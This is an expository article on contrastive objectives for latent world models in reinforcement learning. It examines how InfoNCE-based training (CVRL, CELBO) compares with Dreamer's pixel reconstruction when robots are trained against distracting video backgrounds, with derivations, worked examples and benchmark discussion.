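# Contrastive objectives for latent world models under distracting visual backgrounds

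## Latent world models and the problem of irrelevant backgrounds

A latent world model is a learned model that predicts how an agent's surroundings will change, using a short list of numbers (the *latent state*) instead of the whole images a video predictor would use. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from a reward signal, use such models to train robots, mostly simulated ones, that see through a camera. To get useful information into the latent state, they usually add a decoder that must reconstruct each camera image from it. This works well when the background is plain and still, but if there is a street scene behind the robot, the decoder must also reconstruct the traffic from the latent state.

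A contrastive objective scores the state on whether it matches its own camera image better than it matches other images, without reconstructing the image. A model trained this way can leave background traffic out of its state, and much of the research since 2020 has examined whether it does.

### Acting from camera images

At each time step $t$, the agent receives an image $o_t$, chooses an action $a_t$ (such as a set of joint torques) and collects a scalar reward $r_t$. One image is rarely enough to choose a good action. For example, a single frame of a swinging pole shows its angle but not its speed. The agent therefore has to infer the state from the whole history of images and actions. This setup is called a partially observable Markov decision process.

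According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), predicting future images directly "can be expensive and unnecessary". A latent world model needs only an encoder, a transition model and a reward predictor. The encoder computes the current state from the new image and the previous state and action. The transition model predicts the next state from the current state and action, without the next image. The reward predictor estimates the reward from the state alone. In Dreamer, the agent that Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues introduced in *Dream to Control* (2019), an image contains 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers, while the random part of the state contains 30.

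The policy, the network that picks actions, then practises inside the model. Dreamer starts from states that it encoded from real experience. The policy proposes an action, the transition model predicts the next state, the reward predictor scores it, and the loop runs for 15 steps, with a separate value model to estimate whatever reward lies beyond them. Every link in this chain is a neural network, so the training algorithm can work backwards through it and shift the policy toward actions that raise the predicted reward. Dreamer trains on batches of 50 recorded sequences, each 50 steps long, so one update launches 2,500 of these imagined rollouts, or 37,500 imagined steps, without drawing a single image. (The decoder has no job at this stage. It exists only to give the encoder a training signal.)

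All of this depends on what the state contains. The policy cannot use the position of the robot's foot if the state omits it, and if the state encodes passing cars, the transition model also has to predict them for 15 steps.

Dreamer descends from PlaNet, which Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) described in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*. PlaNet used the same kind of model but had no policy, so at every step it searched through candidate action sequences and chose the best one. The later Dreamer versions kept reconstruction as the main training signal, and according to *TaskSense* (2026), newer world models that use transformers did too.

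### The recurrent state-space model and its objective

PlaNet's lasting contribution was the recurrent state-space model, or RSSM, which splits the state into a deterministic memory $h_t$ and a random part $s_t$:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad \text{prior: } p(s_t \mid h_t), \qquad \text{posterior: } q(s_t \mid h_t, o_t).$$

The *prior* is the model's estimate of the random part before the new image arrives, and the *posterior* is the estimate after the image has corrected it. Suppose the memory records that a walking robot has just pushed off with its left leg. The prior might put the knee at 30 degrees, give or take 5, and the new image might then move the estimate to 34 degrees, give or take 1. No images arrive during imagined rollouts, so the policy trains on priors alone, and they need to be accurate.

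Hafner and colleagues found that planning suffered badly when the model lacked either its deterministic or its random part. A purely deterministic model cannot represent several possible futures, and a planner readily exploits its mistakes. A purely random model has trouble carrying information across many steps.

Ideally, training would maximise the probability that the model assigns to the recorded images and rewards, given the actions. Computing that probability means summing over every possible sequence of hidden states, which is out of reach. The standard way round is to maximise a quantity that can never exceed it, the *evidence lower bound* or ELBO. For the RSSM it reads:

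$$\ln p(\text{images, rewards} \mid \text{actions}) \;\ge\; J_1 + J_2 + \dots + J_T,$$

where time step $t$ contributes

$$J_t = \mathbb{E}_q\Big[\underbrace{\ln p(o_t \mid h_t, s_t)}_{\text{reconstruction}} + \underbrace{\ln p(r_t \mid h_t, s_t)}_{\text{reward}} - \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(q(s_t \mid h_t, o_t)\,\|\,p(s_t \mid h_t)\big)}_{\text{posterior against prior}}\Big]$$

The reconstruction term is the log-probability that the decoder assigns to the observed image. PlaNet's decoder predicts the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1 for each pixel, so maximising this term is equivalent to minimising the squared error summed over all pixels. The reward term does the same for the scalar reward.

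The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence term measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. In the knee example it is about 1.45 nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). It would be zero if the image had only confirmed the prior. The term trains the transition model to predict better and penalizes the encoder for recording anything the prior did not predict. In practice, small KL values go unpenalized, with a threshold of 3 nats in the 2019 Dreamer and 1 nat in DreamerV3, a later version.

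### Why a busy background spoils reconstruction

Squared error weights all pixels equally. In a 64 by 64 image, which has 4,096 pixels, a robot that covers 5% of the image takes up about 205 pixels and the background takes up the other 3,891. If every pixel varies equally from frame to frame, a decoder with no information about the current frame can do no better than draw the average image. Its expected error is the same at every pixel, so if that error is one unit, the loss starts at 4,096 units.

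If the model learns to draw the robot perfectly, the loss falls by 205 units, or 5%. If it instead ignores the robot and learns just enough about the street in the background to remove a tenth of the error there, the loss falls by 389 units, or 9.5%, which is almost twice as much. The two reductions are equal when the model removes 5.3% of the background error. If the state has room for only the robot or the street, minimizing the loss therefore favours encoding the street.

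The percentages depend heavily on the assumption of equal variance. A still background has no variance, so the decoder can store it once in its weights, and the robot then accounts for the whole loss. This is why reconstruction does so well on clean benchmarks. In real footage the sky hardly varies and a passing bus varies a great deal, so the exact percentages change, but the robot is still a small part of the reconstruction target.

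The KL term does little to stop the state from recording the background, because the gain in reconstruction adds up over thousands of pixels. Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1 and that the background's overall brightness varies between clips with a standard deviation of 0.1. One number in the state can record that brightness to within 0.01, which adds about 2.3 nats to the KL penalty. The reconstruction term then rises by about 58 nats per frame (half the squared deviation, times 3,891 background pixels, times three colours). Because the brightness hardly changes within a clip, the memory can carry it forward, so the model incurs the penalty only once but reconstructs every frame better.

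Dreamer also assumes that the current image depends on earlier images only through the current state, so the state has to carry any past information that helps to predict pixels, as Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*. Their example is a self-driving car, where the objective rewards reconstructing the leaves on nearby trees as faithfully as the traffic lights.

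In *Make the Pertinent Salient*, Kim, Lanier and colleagues (2024) tested DreamerV3 with driving videos playing behind the robot, and it failed on all six of their control tasks. They then had the decoder reconstruct only the pixels of the robot and other task-relevant objects, while the encoder still received the full image. With exact masks from the simulator, the agent did about as well as a Dreamer trained without background video, except on the running cheetah task, probably because the mask left out the ground. The encoder could therefore handle a distracting background as long as the decoder didn't have to reconstruct it.

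Other groups have examined what the latent state contains. In *Contrastive Variational Reinforcement Learning for Complex Observations*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2020) showed that a reconstruction model's images were blurry and no longer tracked the robot when the background was natural video. In *StarWM*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026) built a toy world in which a geometric shape jumps to a random position at every step while the agent's actions control its form, size and colour. They trained probes, small models that predict a known quantity from a frozen state. The probes recovered the random, useless position almost perfectly from DreamerV3's state, but after 15 imagined steps they could no longer reliably recover the shape's form.

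An agent can sometimes learn a task even when its latent state encodes an irrelevant background. Freed and colleagues trained DreamerV3 on a simulated robot arm in front of indoor scenes, using one still scene per episode from a pool of 88. For each encoded frame, they then found the five most similar frames from other episodes. On a cube-lifting task, about 41% of these neighbours shared the frame's background, compared with roughly 1% for a state that ignored the background. DreamerV3 still learned to lift the cube about as well as their own method, though it had about three times as many parameters, so a model with spare capacity can encode a still background and learn the task anyway. With moving video backgrounds, DreamerV3 performed far worse than their method.

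### Picking an image out of a line-up

A contrastive objective trains the model to recognize the image that belongs with a state instead of redrawing it. For example, the state at one moment might be compared with eight images, of which one belongs with that state (the *positive sample*) and seven come from other moments or other episodes (the *negative samples*). A scoring function rates how well each image fits the state, and training raises the positive sample's score relative to the others. The objective uses no decoder, and its loss contains no pixel errors.

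Under a contrastive objective, what the state needs to encode depends on the negatives. If they show the robot in other poses against the same background, only the pose distinguishes the true observation from them. If each negative has a different video playing behind the robot, the video alone is enough to identify the true observation, so a state that encodes nothing about the pose could still get a perfect score.

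*Mutual information* makes this more precise. It measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(x; y) = \mathbb{E}_{p(x,y)}\left[\ln \frac{p(x, y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}\right].$$

Suppose the robot faces left or right with equal probability, and the state contains one digit that gives the direction correctly 90% of the time. Each of the two correct combinations has probability 0.45, compared with 0.25 if the digit and direction were independent, so its log ratio is ln(0.45/0.25) = 0.59. Each wrong combination has probability 0.05 and a log ratio of ln(0.05/0.25) = −1.61. The mutual information is the average log ratio, 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61, or about 0.37 nats (0.53 bits). A digit that was always right would carry ln 2 = 0.69 nats (1 bit), and one that was right half the time would carry no information.

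If the state also records which of 200 equally likely background videos is playing, its mutual information with the image rises by ln 200, or 5.3 nats. That is about fourteen times what the noisy direction digit adds, even though knowing the video is of no use for walking. Mutual information counts dependence of any kind, which matters here because the standard contrastive loss, InfoNCE, gives a lower bound on this mutual information. Ma and colleagues replace the ELBO's reconstruction term with InfoNCE to get what they call the contrastive evidence lower bound (CELBO).

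### The test beds

Most of the experiments use the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies with simple tasks, which *dm_control* (2020) documents. A two-legged walker has to stand, walk or run. A two-link arm (the reacher) has to touch a target whose position changes between episodes. A cup has to catch the ball that hangs from it, and a cart has to swing up a pole and balance it. Each step gives a reward between 0 and 1 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the *return*, the total reward for the episode, ranges from 0 to 1,000. The running cheetah's reward is a tenth of its speed in metres per second, capped at 1, so a steady 5 metres per second would give a return of 500. *dm_control* treats any return under 800 as a sure sign of suboptimal behaviour.

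The stock suite cannot test whether a model ignores irrelevant things, because it shows hardly any. The camera, lighting and background never change. Researchers therefore add *distractors*. In the formal definition that Kim and colleagues use, the world has a relevant part and an irrelevant part. The reward depends only on the relevant part, and the future of the relevant part depends only on that part and the agent's actions. A video playing behind the robot is a distractor under this definition.

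Which video is up to each group, and the choices differ quite a lot:

- Ma and colleagues took clips from the ImageNet challenge (the ILSVRC dataset). So did *INFOrmation Prioritization through EmPOWERment in Visual Model-Based RL* (2022), with 200 colour videos for training and 50 for testing. One video in three there also showed a recorded robot much like the one the agent controls.
- *AD3* (2024) used driving clips from Kinetics, a collection of human-action videos, and turned them grey, as several earlier papers had done. It also ran separate tests with a second, similar robot moving in the background.
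- Kim and colleagues used the Kinetics driving clips too, in colour. So did *Contrastive World Models* (2026) with its Kinetics footage, noting that colour may be harder than grey.
- Zhang and colleagues ran their tests twice, once with the video in its proper order and once with its frames in random order.

Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) built *The Distracting Control Suite* to standardize tests with visual distractions. It covers six tasks and varies the background, the colours of all the bodies in the scene, and the camera position. The backgrounds are clips from DAVIS, a video-segmentation dataset. A number between 0 and 1 sets the difficulty of the colour and camera changes. At 0.2, the camera can swing up to 18 degrees around or above the robot, roll by as much, and sit at 0.9 to 1.3 times its usual distance. Background difficulty depends mostly on the number of clips used, up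 to 60 for training, with 30 more for testing.

Each change can be *static*, fixed for the length of an episode, or *dynamic*. A dynamic background plays to the end of the clip and then runs in reverse, so it never cuts, and a model can learn to predict it. The video fills a different share of the picture from task to task, because the suite keeps the floor solid for the walker and the cheetah but makes it fully transparent for the reacher. Stone and colleagues found that the three changes together hurt performance by more than the product of their separate effects. The suite is still in use, and Freed and colleagues chose it as their main benchmark in November 2026.

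A shared benchmark has not made results comparable by itself, because papers still choose different settings within it and different footage outside it. Srivastava, Talbott and colleagues ran into this in *Robust Robotic Control from Pixels using Contrastive Recurrent State-Space Models* (2021) when comparing their contrastive model, CoRe, with DBC, which groups states by future rewards, and PSE, which groups them by future optimal actions. DBC's published results used Kinetics driving clips, while PSE's used two DAVIS clips. When the team ran DBC's code on the two DAVIS clips, its return on the pole-swinging task was 198, compared with the published 650. Some of that gap may come from the re-run itself. But the setting also mattered a lot in the comparison with PSE, which used only DAVIS footage. With two training videos, PSE had the higher average return on five of the six tasks, and with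 sixty, CoRe did.

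## How the contrastive objective replaces reconstruction

Ma and colleagues built Contrastive Variational Reinforcement Learning (CVRL) by modifying Dreamer's code. The agent keeps the RSSM, the reward predictor and the KL term but has no decoder. To derive its objective, the CELBO, they rewrote the ELBO's reconstruction term as mutual information and then bounded the mutual information with InfoNCE. The rewriting is exact only for a perfect decoder, and the bound is valid as long as the negatives are independent draws.

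### Rewriting the reconstruction term

The reconstruction term at step $t$ is the average of $\ln p_\theta(o_t \mid s_t)$. (From here on $s_t$ stands for the whole state, memory included, and $\theta$ marks a quantity that a network computes.) Subtract $\ln p(o_t)$ and add it back, where $p(o_t)$ is the probability of seeing this image at all, whatever the state:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ln p_\theta(o_t \mid s_t)\big] = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{p_\theta(o_t \mid s_t)}{p(o_t)}\right] + \mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(o_t)\big].$$

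Nothing has changed yet. Now treat $p_\theta(o_t \mid s_t)$ as the true conditional probability, meaning the real frequency with which this image goes with this state. The fraction then equals $p(o_t, s_t) / (p(o_t)\,p(s_t))$, and the average of its logarithm is the mutual information:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ln p_\theta(o_t \mid s_t)\big] = I(s_t; o_t) + \mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(o_t)\big].$$

The last term depends only on the recorded images, not on the model's weights, so Ma and colleagues drop it. This leaves the mutual information between state and image, which training can increase without reconstructing the image.

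The averages here are over the whole replay buffer, which stores past episodes. Mutual information is defined only for a distribution of states and images, whereas reconstruction error can be computed for a single image.

### Scoring a line-up

Computing $I(s;o)$ directly would require the probability of any given camera image, which is harder than the decoding it was meant to replace. InfoNCE gets round this with a classification task. Take one state $s$ and $K$ images, where $o_1$ is the positive and $o_2, \dots, o_K$ are negatives drawn independently from the same pool of images. Then

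$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{f(s, o_1)}{f(s, o_1) + f(s, o_2) + \dots + f(s, o_K)}\right], \qquad I(s; o) \ge \ln K - \mathcal{L}.$$

The function $f$ gives each pair a positive score. The fraction is the probability that the model puts on the right image, so $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary loss of a classifier with $K$ options. Substituting the bound for the mutual information gives the contribution of step $t$ to the CELBO:

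$$J_t^{\text{CELBO}} = \big(\ln K - \mathcal{L}_t\big) + \mathbb{E}_q\big[\ln p(r_t \mid s_t)\big] - \mathbb{E}_q\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(s_t \mid h_t, o_t)\,\|\,p(s_t \mid h_t)\big)\big].$$

Ma and colleagues print this bound without the $\ln K$, and they describe the images in the denominator as "irrelevant observations", which would exclude the positive. Since $\ln K$ is a constant, omitting it doesn't affect training. But the omission makes the printed bound trivial, because the right-hand side can never exceed zero and mutual information is never negative. Nguyen, Shu and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Predictive Coding For Model-Based Planning In Latent Space*, divide the denominator by $K$ instead, which is equivalent to adding $\ln K$.

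Leaving the positive out of the denominator would be an error, because the model could then raise the "bound" without limit by raising the positive's score, whatever the true mutual information was. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole et al., 2019) shows that if the encoder's own probabilities serve as scores and the denominator is an average, dropping the positive turns the lower bound into an upper bound.

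For the score, CVRL uses the bilinear form

$$f(s, o) = \exp\big(z^\top W s'\big).$$

Here $z$ and $s'$ are vectors of 200 numbers, computed from the image and the state respectively, and $W$ is a learned 200 × 200 matrix. Multiplying $s'$ by $W$ gives a prediction of $z$, and the dot product of this prediction with $z$ is large when the two match. The exponential makes the score positive.

Hafner and colleagues had already tried a contrastive variant with a different score in the Dreamer paper. They used Bayes' rule to rewrite the ratio $p(o \mid s)/p(o)$ as $p(s \mid o)/p(s)$. A network predicts a distribution over states from each candidate image, and the score is the probability of the actual state under that distribution. The candidate images are compared in the same way as before.

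The table gives an example with four images. Its first column lists the exponent $z^\top W s'$ for each image, with the positive first.

| Exponents | Probability on the positive | Loss | $\ln 4$ − loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.37 |
| 5, 5, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 0, 5, 0, 0 | 0.007 | 5.02 | −3.63 |

With exponents 5, 0, 0, 0 the model assigns nearly all the probability to the right image, and the bound comes close to its maximum of $\ln 4 = 1.39$ nats. In the row with two fives, a negative fits the state as well as the positive does, perhaps because the state records only the robot's pose and the robot has the same pose in both images. The state narrows four candidates to two, which gives about $\ln 2 = 0.69$ nats. In the last row, the model confidently picks the wrong image and the value is negative. A single set of candidates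 can give a negative value because the bound applies to the average over many sets.

Only differences between exponents matter, so adding 100 to all four would leave every row unchanged. The loss therefore measures how well an image fits the state compared with the alternatives, not in absolute terms.

### Why it is a lower bound

If image $i$ is the positive, the probability of drawing a given set of images is $p(o_i \mid s)$ times $p(o_j)$ for every other image $j$. Dividing by the product of $p(o_j)$ over all the images, including $i$, leaves $p(o_i \mid s)/p(o_i)$. This product is the same whichever image is the positive, so an ideal classifier scores each image in proportion to that ratio, however many negatives there are. If the state records only which of 200 equally likely videos is playing, the ratio is 200 for images with that video and 0 for the rest.

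This is the same ratio that appears in the mutual information. The classifier learns it from examples without having to model the probability of an image.

That explains why InfoNCE has something to do with mutual information, but it doesn't prove the bound. van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced the loss with a proof that replaced the sum over negatives by its expected value, an approximation that improves as $K$ grows. *MInCo* (2025), a much later world model, still reproduces that argument in its appendix. Poole and colleagues gave the first proof with no approximation. The appendix of *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) has a shorter one, which goes like this:

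1. Take any decoder $q(o \mid s)$, good or bad. The average of $\ln q(o \mid s)/p(o)$ is never more than $I(s;o)$, because the shortfall is the average KL divergence between the true conditional distribution and $q$, and a KL divergence is never negative.
2. Build a particular decoder out of line-ups. Write $w$ for the share of the total score that image $o$ gets against $K-1$ random negatives, and set $q(o \mid s) = p(o) \times \mathbb{E}[K w]$, with the average taken over the negatives. This is a proper probability distribution. In a line-up of $K$ random images the shares add up to 1, and since the images are interchangeable each gets $1/K$ on average, so $\mathbb{E}[Kw]$ averages out to 1.
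3. Put this decoder into step 1. The $p(o)$ cancels, which leaves $I(s;o) \ge \mathbb{E}\big[\ln \mathbb{E}[Kw]\big]$. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so $I(s;o) \ge \mathbb{E}[\ln (Kw)] = \ln K - \mathcal{L}$.

Step 2 also shows that CVRL has a decoder, in a sense. It raises the probability of the images that fit the state, among those that occur, but it can't generate new ones.

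### The ceiling

The share $w$ is at most 1, so the loss is at least 0 and the bound cannot exceed $\ln K$. In CVRL every other frame in the batch serves as a negative. Ma and colleagues give the batch dimensions only as symbols, but Dreamer's batch of 50 sequences of 50 frames would give 2,500 candidates and limit the bound to $\ln 2500$, about 7.8 nats. Even if a state held 20 nats of information about its image, the bound could not exceed 7.8. Reaching 20 would require about 485 million candidate images.

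A better estimator wouldn't remove this limit entirely. McAllester (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that any high-confidence lower bound computed from $N$ samples, without assumptions about the distribution, cannot grow faster than $\ln N$. Poole and colleagues describe estimators that can exceed InfoNCE's ceiling, but whose estimates vary widely from batch to batch.

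Because of this ceiling, the state gains little more information in training once the model reliably picks the right image, as in the table's top row. The loss is then close to zero and provides almost no gradient, even if the state still lacks information the task requires. A reconstruction loss continues to provide a gradient until the reconstructed image is perfect.

A bilinear score also loosens the bound because it can't represent every possible ratio, but this may help. Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019), in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, trained encoders to match the top half of a handwritten digit with its bottom half, and varied the score function. InfoNCE came close to its $\ln K$ ceiling with every score, so they compared tightness using a related bound without that ceiling. A small neural network gave a tighter bound than the bilinear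 score. But when a linear classifier had to recognize the digit, features from the encoder trained with the network were barely better than raw pixels, while those from the encoder trained with the bilinear score were clearly better. This was one experiment on digits, not robot control, but it is a reason not to equate a tighter bound with a better state.

### Where the derivation is exact and where it is not

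Dropping $\mathbb{E}[\ln p(o_t)]$ does not change the gradients, because the term depends on the data in the replay buffer and not on the model's weights. Without this term, the CELBO is no longer a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the data, although Ma and colleagues write it as one. When pixels are stored as integers, $\ln p(o_t)$ can be thousands of nats below zero, so the true log-likelihood can lie far below the CELBO.

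The step that treats the decoder's output as the true conditional probability is a different matter. The full identity, which follows from step 1 of the proof, has a third term:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ln p_\theta(o \mid s)\big] = I(s; o) + \mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(o)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(o \mid s)\,\|\,p_\theta(o \mid s)\big)\big].$$

This KL term is zero only if the decoder is perfect, and PlaNet's decoder, with its fixed variance of 1, is far from perfect. If the state determines each of the 12,288 values in an image, on a scale from 0 to 1, up to an independent error of 0.1, the term is about 1.8 nats per value, or roughly 22,000 nats per image.

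Up to the same constant, Dreamer's reconstruction term and the InfoNCE term are both lower bounds on the mutual information, and either can be larger. Maximizing the observation likelihood is therefore not equivalent in general to maximizing the mutual information, and the CELBO is not in general a lower bound on the original ELBO, although Ma and colleagues state that both hold.

The mismatch between the two objectives is also why the replacement is useful. In the earlier example, recording the background's brightness raised the reconstruction term by about 58 nats, whereas an objective based on mutual information increases by only about 2.3. If the two objectives were equivalent, the contrastive one would also favor whatever covers the most pixels.

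The CELBO can still be treated as a lower bound on the likelihood of a different model. The line-up decoder from the proof is a proper distribution over images, so it can replace the pixel decoder in the RSSM. The resulting model has its own ELBO, and the CELBO, with $\ln K$ and the constant restored, lies below that ELBO.

*InfoNCE is a Variational Autoencoder* (Aitchison and Ganev, 2021) analyzes a related model with one image and one state, using as the decoder the true conditional distribution that the encoder implies. The ELBO then reduces to a constant minus the KL divergence between the overall distribution of states and the prior. The ELBO's usual KL term fully cancels the gain from making the state informative about the image, so an encoder that extracts noise can do as well as one that finds the object. In an RSSM the cancellation is only partial, because the prior comes from the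 memory, and information the memory already predicted does not increase the KL term.

Aitchison and Ganev need two linked observations, such as successive frames, to recover InfoNCE itself. With unlimited negatives and a particular prior, InfoNCE equals their model's ELBO up to a constant. They consider this a better justification for InfoNCE than mutual information, which it bounds only loosely.

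The bound also requires independent images, and CVRL's are not. With 50 sequences of 50 frames, 49 of the 2,499 negatives come from the positive's own sequence, and the others also come in runs of 50. Tschannen and colleagues proved that with dependent samples InfoNCE is in general neither a lower nor an upper bound. When they tested it on pairs of Gaussian variables that shared one random offset across a whole batch, the estimate exceeded the true mutual information. Frames that share a video background are dependent in a similar way. So for CVRL, $\ln K - \mathcal{L}$ is best read as a training signal, not as a measure of how much information the state contains.

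### One training step

With Dreamer's batch size, a single update of CVRL's world model goes as follows:

1. Sample 50 sequences of 50 steps from the replay buffer, each with its images, actions and rewards.
2. Run every image through a convolutional encoder with four layers.
3. Roll the RSSM along each sequence to get a prior and a posterior at every step. The resulting state has 200 numbers of memory and 30 sampled from the posterior.
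4. Map all 2,500 states and all 2,500 images to lists of 200 numbers and score every pair with $W$. This gives a table of 6.25 million scores with the true pairs on the diagonal. Each row is one state's line-up.
5. Add up the classification loss over the rows, the error of the reward predictor and the KL term.
6. Send the gradient back through the whole chain and update the encoder, the RSSM, $W$ and the reward predictor together.

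The state at step 30 depends on the memory of steps 1 to 29, so if the model matches that state to the wrong candidate frame, the resulting gradient also corrects how the model processes earlier frames.

The policy and its value model then train on imagined rollouts, as in Dreamer, but CVRL makes two additions. It also trains the policy on the recorded sequences with soft actor-critic, a standard method that learns from real transitions without a world model, because Ma and colleagues expected the model's predictions to be less reliable in complicated scenes. When it acts, it refines the policy's proposed actions by unrolling the model for 15 steps and following the gradient of the predicted value. Both additions are separate from the contrastive loss, so comparing CVRL with Dreamer does not isolate the effect of the objective.

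The model still predicts the reward directly. Ma and colleagues give a practical reason: the reward is a single number and easy to predict, whereas the quality of contrastive learning depends heavily on the negatives. Training in imagination also requires a reward value to add up at each step, and a bilinear score would only identify which of several candidate rewards fits best. On tasks where the reward is nearly always 0, almost all the candidates would be identical. The argument against reconstructing images doesn't apply to rewards either, since a reward contains no background to waste capacity on.

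The choice between predicting and contrasting can differ for each signal the agent receives. *Combining Reconstruction and Contrastive Methods for Multimodal Representations in RL* (2023) applies this to robots that have a camera and sensors for their own motion, choosing the loss separately for each sensor.

### Where the idea came from

InfoNCE comes from Contrastive Predictive Coding (CPC), by van den Oord and colleagues. They also objected to predicting every detail, noting that an image may hold thousands of bits while a label with 1,024 categories holds 10. In CPC, an encoder turns each piece of a signal into a short vector, and a recurrent network summarizes the vectors so far into a context. The model is trained to use this context to pick out the true vector $k$ steps later from a set of others. It scores each candidate with the bilinear function that CVRL uses, with a separate matrix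 $W_k$ for each distance.

The main test by van den Oord and colleagues used recorded speech. From about a second of sound, the model predicted up to 120 milliseconds ahead in 10-millisecond steps. The researchers then froze the model and trained a linear classifier on its representations to identify which of 41 speech sounds the speaker was making. The classifier was right 64.6% of the time, compared with 27.6% when it used an untrained network and 74.6% for a network trained on the labels from the start. A second classifier identified the speaker among 251 people with 97.4% accuracy. A speaker's voice stays the same throughout a clip, much as a background video does, and the model's representation contained information about the voice as well as the speech sounds.

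Accuracy on speech sounds depended heavily on how far ahead the model predicted, falling to 28.5% with only 2 steps, about what an untrained network gives. Adding CPC as a side task for an agent clearly improved learning in four of five 3D game environments and made no difference in the fifth.

CVRL uses the same contrastive loss as CPC. CPC uses *future-frame contrast*, which compares a predicted state with an image that was not used to compute that state. CVRL instead uses *current-frame contrast*, in which the model computes the posterior state $s_t$ using the image $o_t$ and must then pick out that same image. The ELBO leads only to the current-frame version, because its reconstruction term is the log-likelihood of $o_t$ given $s_t$.

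In this respect CVRL is closer to Deep InfoMax, which appeared in *Learning deep representations by mutual information estimation and maximization* (2018), the same year as CPC. Deep InfoMax works on still pictures. In its local version, as described in *Learning Representations by Maximizing Mutual Information Across Views* (2019), one encoder produces a summary of the whole picture at its last layer and a grid of local features at an earlier layer, and training maximizes the mutual information between the summary and each local feature. Both methods descend from the InfoMax principle, which is to choose the representation that has the most mutual information with its input. Tschannen and colleagues trace this principle to Ralph Linsker's work in 1988.

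*Contrastive World Models* uses a contrastive objective in a Dreamer-style agent. Like CVRL, it starts by subtracting $\ln p(o_t)$, but it then uses the state and the actions that follow to identify a frame several steps later. It scores each patch of that frame separately, as Deep InfoMax does, and averages the results. It keeps the reward and KL terms. The derivation justifies the subtraction but not the use of a later frame, which is an additional choice about what the state should be useful for.

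## What theory says the objective keeps and discards

The lack of a decoder does not by itself explain CVRL's robustness to distracting backgrounds. As the previous section showed, the reconstruction and contrastive losses both bound the same mutual information between state and image, and a state that stores the whole image, background included, maximizes it. Ma and colleagues nevertheless credit the missing decoder, because contrastive learning "avoids pixel-level reconstruction of complex observations", and *Contrastive World Models* gives much the same reason six years later.

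### Two bounds with the same optimum

David Barber and Felix Agakov published the bound behind the reconstruction term in 2003, and Poole and colleagues derive InfoNCE from the same starting point. A state cannot share more information with an image than the image contains, and it reaches that limit if a decoder could recover every pixel from it. So with unlimited capacity, an ideal decoder and unlimited negatives, both losses are lowest when the state keeps everything in the image.

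The KL term changes this, but it changes it for both objectives alike. Write $u_t$ for the random part of the state and $h_t$ for the memory. Poole and colleagues show that a KL term of this kind is an upper bound on mutual information. In the RSSM, the average KL is at least $I(u_t; o_t \mid h_t)$, the information that the random part takes from the new image beyond what the memory already held, and it equals that amount when the prior is as good as it can be. The chain rule of information theory then gives

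$$\underbrace{I(h_t, u_t;\, o_t)}_{\text{ideal image term}} - \underbrace{I(u_t;\, o_t \mid h_t)}_{\text{ideal KL term}} = I(h_t;\, o_t).$$

Apart from the reward term and a constant, the ideal value of both the ELBO and the CELBO is the information that the memory holds about an image the model has not yet seen. Storing details of the new image that the memory could not have predicted raises the image term and the KL penalty equally, so it leaves the ideal objective unchanged. Storing anything that helps predict later images raises the objective, whether it is the robot's momentum or the video behind the robot. If the state records which of 200 still backgrounds an episode has, the 5.3 nats cancel at the first step. Remembering the background then adds 5.3 nats at every later step with no further KL penalty, up to the ceiling on the contrastive bound.

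Nguyen and colleagues argue that CVRL, by contrasting a state with its own image, still encourages the model to encode as much of the image as possible. This is true of the contrastive term alone, but in the full objective it applies only to information that the KL term doesn't penalize. CVRL leaves KL values below 3 nats unpenalized, so the state can encode about 3 nats from each frame without penalty, and the contrastive term favours whichever 3 nats best tell the frames apart.

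If the two objectives coincide when every network is ideal, then Dreamer's failure with video backgrounds must come from the ways that real decoders and contrastive scores fall short of that ideal.

### Where the two losses part

The most obvious shortfall is that the decoder's squared error weights content by pixel area and variance. Suppose the only visible sign that a foot has touched the ground is a 2 × 2 patch of pixels that switches between black and white, each half the time. Recording the patch's colour reduces the reconstruction loss by about 1.5 nats (half the variance of 0.25, times 12 colour values). Recording the background's brightness, in the example from earlier sections, reduces it by about 58. The reconstruction loss therefore gives the brightness about 39 times as much weight as the footfall. An information measure assigns ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the footfall and 2.3 to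 the brightness, a ratio of about 3.3.

The contrastive loss closes most of the gap, but it still favors the background. It rewards telling candidates apart, so size on the screen matters only to the extent that it helps do so. This is a good reason to expect a contrastive model to encode a small robot, but no reason to expect it to discard a large background video.

The KL penalty hardly matters under reconstruction but matters more under a contrastive loss. With an ideal score, recording the brightness improves the contrastive term only as much as it increases the KL penalty, and with an imperfect score the improvement will often be smaller. The penalty can then favor discarding content that the memory could not have predicted.

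Reconstruction and CVRL also differ in their targets. A decoder has to match fixed pixels, while CVRL compares the state with an embedding from a trained encoder. If the encoder leaves the background out of the embedding, storing the background in the state does not help distinguish the positive from the negatives. But the contrastive loss also trains the encoder, and removing information about the image from the embedding can never increase the information it shares with the state. The loss therefore gives the encoder no incentive to drop the background, and wherever the background helps to pick out the right frame, the gradient pushes the encoder to keep it.

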